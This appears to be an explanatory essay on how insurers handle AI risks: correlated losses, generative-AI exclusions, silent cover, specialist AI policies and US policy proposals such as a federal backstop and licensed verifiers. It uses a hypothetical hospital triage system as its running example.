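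Insurers take seriously the danger that one AI failure could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon warned that they can't afford an AI provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues found no product on the market that covers this build-up of losses. Conventional software can also fail at many companies at once, as it did in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS cites. CSIS's argument that ordinary cyberattacks are different because they don't automatically spread between companies is therefore only partly true. Insurers still sell cyber policies, so correlated losses make cover smaller and more expensive, but not always impossible.

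### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Since January 2026, standard American forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover a business's liability for injuries and property damage. Verisk, the company behind the forms, described them to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from a business's coverage for its products and finished work.

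The exclusion forms are optional. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. Insurers do not always use the exclusions once approved. AIG obtained the option but says it has no current plans to use it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, and no replacement product from fully state-regulated insurers. The number of records does not show how many customers have lost cover.

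*Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers had still not addressed AI in their policies in September. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), believes that many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it. She may be right, but her company sells insurers evidence about AI risks and benefits from concern about them.

While some insurers are pulling back from covering AI risks, others in Britain are adding explicit AI cover to their main business policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, sees no clear evidence of AI exclusions in cyber insurance, where most policies still cover attacks that use AI.

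Two studies of the whole market give opposite impressions of how much AI risk insurers cover. The Geneva Association compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This overstates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 products and exclusions, including specialist AI policies. Where insurers had taken a visible position, 53% of the combinations were covered, 20% were excluded and the rest were unclear. This probably overstates the cover, as they acknowledge, because it relies on insurers' public claims and not on the contracts.

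### How the wording decides a claim

The standard exclusion applies to injuries "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Triage software built on a general language model would clearly fit this definition. Software that calculates a score from pulse and blood pressure probably wouldn't, unless a court treated the score as a "response". A hospital could therefore be covered for an injury caused by the scoring software but not for the same injury caused by the same kind of mistake in the language-model software.

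The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed much broader wording, which excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a lawyer who merely mentions AI in a complaint could remove the defendant's cover. Suppose a policy would otherwise cover the hospital for these claims:

| What happened | "Arising out of" generative AI | "Any actual or alleged use" of AI |
|---|---|---|
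| A faulty update to software built on a language model | No cover | No cover |
| A wrong ranking by software that only calculates a score | Probably cover | No cover |
| A nurse's own mistake, which the patient wrongly blames on software | Probably cover | No cover |

A wrong ranking that a nurse approved is harder to classify. The patient could blame the software, the nurse or both, and a broad reading of "arising out of" would favour the insurer. The hospital should negotiate for wording that excludes only injuries caused mainly by AI.

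A hospital also needs to check its malpractice policy, since hospitals usually rely on that insurance for injuries to patients. The three standard forms change only general liability policies, but Berkley's exclusions also apply to other types, including policies for professional mistakes.

### Silent cover

When a policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it, insurers call any cover for AI losses "silent". The hospital's malpractice policy might cover negligent treatment without specifying whether that includes a computer's ranking. The hospital would probably be covered, but it might have to go to court to establish this. In a related dispute in February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

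Policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI risks, known as silent cover, are also risky for insurers, who may have to pay for a danger they never priced. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and others estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover.

Insurers faced a similar question with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused large losses under policies that didn't mention cyberattacks, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to state whether each policy covered them. Many insurers excluded cyberattacks, and a separate market for cyber insurance grew. That market took about 20 years to mature. If AI insurance develops as slowly, hospitals could wait a long time for cover.

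### Specialist AI policies

Several insurers already sell cover designed for AI. CSIS and Leung and colleagues describe some of the main products.

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performing below an agreed level | Both sides agree on the measure in advance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulations | Up to $25m |
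| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50m, with certification and quarterly outside tests |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | The claim must arrive while the policy is in force |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

A $50 million limit is close to what the hospital wants, but the conditions for a payout matter as much as the limit. Suppose the triage company bought a performance policy that paid out if its software ranked more than 1 patient in 1,000 too low. The policy would pay out after a bad update that pushed errors above that rate. It would not pay out for the 50 ordinary errors a year, because they are exactly the level the company promised. It also would not pay out if nurses caught fewer of the errors, because the software's own error rate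 would stay the same.

Testudo's condition is common in liability insurance, but it can leave customers unexpectedly without cover. If a patient sued two years after the injury and the hospital had let the policy lapse, the hospital might not be insured. AXA XL's policy probably wouldn't help the hospital either, because the hospital uses another company's software. CSIS notes that such customers are harder to insure because they can't inspect the model themselves.

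The insurer's checks may help patients more than its payments. AIUC's quarterly tests could reveal software changes that an annual questionnaire would miss. They would protect the hospital's patients only if they covered triage, and ideally they would cover the nurses too. Trout, who works for AIUC, expects exclusions to create openings for specialists like his employer. That seems likely for risks that insurers can test, but a specialist with 100 customers on one model would face the same €5 billion problem as any other insurer.

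### What Anthropic told investors

The companies that make the most capable models can't fully insure themselves. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

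The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence about the insurance market than about the likelihood of a catastrophe. Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger in a prospectus, but Anthropic also has the money and the motive to buy as much cover as it can get. OpenAI, its main rival, reportedly had no more than $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025.

Even ordinary lawsuits can cost more than an AI company's insurance covers. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover such costs, according to EconoFact, a website on economic policy. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so it can survive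 a loss that would force a hospital to close.

### Managing without cover

AI companies operate with far less insurance than they might need, so CSIS's claim that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited" is too strong as a general rule. But a hospital without insurance has to find another way to pay for a year of heavy losses, and each option has a serious weakness.

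A faulty update would cost the hospital €64 million in the year it happened, and the hospital has €20 million in reserves. If it added €1 million a year, it would take 44 years to reach €64 million, with about a 59% chance of a faulty update before then.

A **captive insurer** is an insurance company that belongs to the business it insures. It can buy cover from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, but otherwise it has only the money its owner puts in. A hundred hospital groups could own one together and pay in €1 million a year each. This would work fairly well if they used separate software, but if they all used the same product and it failed, they would need €5 billion in the same year.

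**The triage company could promise to repay damages that its software causes**, but suppliers often cap such promises. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the hospital had a similar contract and paid €2 million a year for its triage software, it could recover the cost of one serious harm out of 30. Large AI companies promise to protect customers against copyright and similar claims, but CSIS notes that this protection excludes injury, death and employment discrimination. A triage company that relies on a general model may face the same cap when it tries to recover money from the model's provider.

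If the hospital used the software at only one of its five sites, damages in a year with a faulty update would be about €19 million, just within its reserves. But patients at the other four sites would lose the benefit of the software. Using it at all five sites and trying each update at one site first would be better for both patients and the budget.

### Four proposals for the US market

A CSIS report makes four proposals to help private insurers cover more AI risks. Fathom, the nonprofit that devised the idea behind the fourth proposal, sponsored the report.

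**An incident database.** NIST would collect anonymous reports of AI failures, much as NASA collects reports of near misses from pilots. Reporting would be voluntary for companies, except for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The idea has wide support, including from Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who are sceptical that insurers can regulate AI. To show how often losses occur, as CSIS expects, the database would also need to record how much companies use each kind of system. Forty reports of faulty triage updates would be a reported failure rate of 10% if hospitals had installed 400 updates, but only 0.1% if they had installed 40,000.

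**A working group of state and federal regulators** would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map what American businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI, excludes it or does not mention it. CSIS accepts that some insurers would respond by adding exclusions. The hospital might then lose cover that a court would have upheld, but it would know before a patient was injured and could look for other cover.

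A federal backstop is a government promise to pay for losses too large for private insurers. CSIS prefers the American system for nuclear accidents, in which each operator's own insurance pays first, then the industry as a whole, then the government. AIUC and its co-authors suggest a first layer of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Under this scheme, taxpayers would probably pay nothing towards the €5 billion loss from the update.

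The main objection to a government backstop is moral hazard, since companies may take more risks if the government pays for the worst losses. Making the industry pay first reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. CSIS also says a backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out, but this overlooks the risk the government would carry in the meantime. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely to limit disputes over coverage. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion.

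**Licensed verifiers.** Publicly licensed independent organisations would check AI systems, and insurers could rely on the results. Connecticut plans to license up to five verifiers in a trial from July 2027. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that AI companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a licence and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but a verifier that wanted repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

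A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified system's developer or user is not liable for the harms the verifier checked for. To overcome this presumption, an injured patient would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or deception. The bill would make AI easier to insure partly by making patients bear more of the losses, which is a poor way to solve the problem.

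The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the insurance market needs much help. They argue that worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is growing. The new products support their argument for ordinary losses. It is less convincing for a fault that affects thousands of customers at once, because nobody yet sells cover for that.

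### What a refusal says about the risk

Insurers can usually charge more for a risk they know is high, so an outright refusal more often means that they can't estimate the risk, or that too many customers could claim at once. A refusal is therefore not necessarily expert evidence that a system is dangerous. In the example of the 100 hospital groups, each has a 2% yearly chance of a faulty update, whether their software is separate or shared. An insurer with €1 billion could cover them all only if the software were separate.

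Terrorism insurance shows that insurers' refusal to cover a risk can depend heavily on circumstances. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) note that insuring terrorism looked hopeless in autumn 2001, yet a thriving market now covers every region of the United States. This market developed without the danger of terrorism disappearing, but the government had agreed to share extreme losses, so the example doesn't show that private insurers would have returned on their own.

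Insurers also learned to estimate losses they had never experienced. Each year, the US Treasury describes an invented attack and requires most insurers in the market to calculate their losses from it. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI, and note that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An exercise on a shared triage update could reveal the €5 billion loss before it happened. To set a premium, insurers would also need to know whether the yearly probability was 2% or 0.2%, which the exercise would not show.

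An insurer's refusal is more informative when the insurer has examined the system and covers similar ones. If it insured three triage products and rejected a fourth after testing it, the hospital should find out why before using that product. If the insurer refused only because it had no data on faulty updates, the refusal would not be evidence that the software was dangerous, but it would give the hospital good reason to ask what the provider's 2% estimate is based on.
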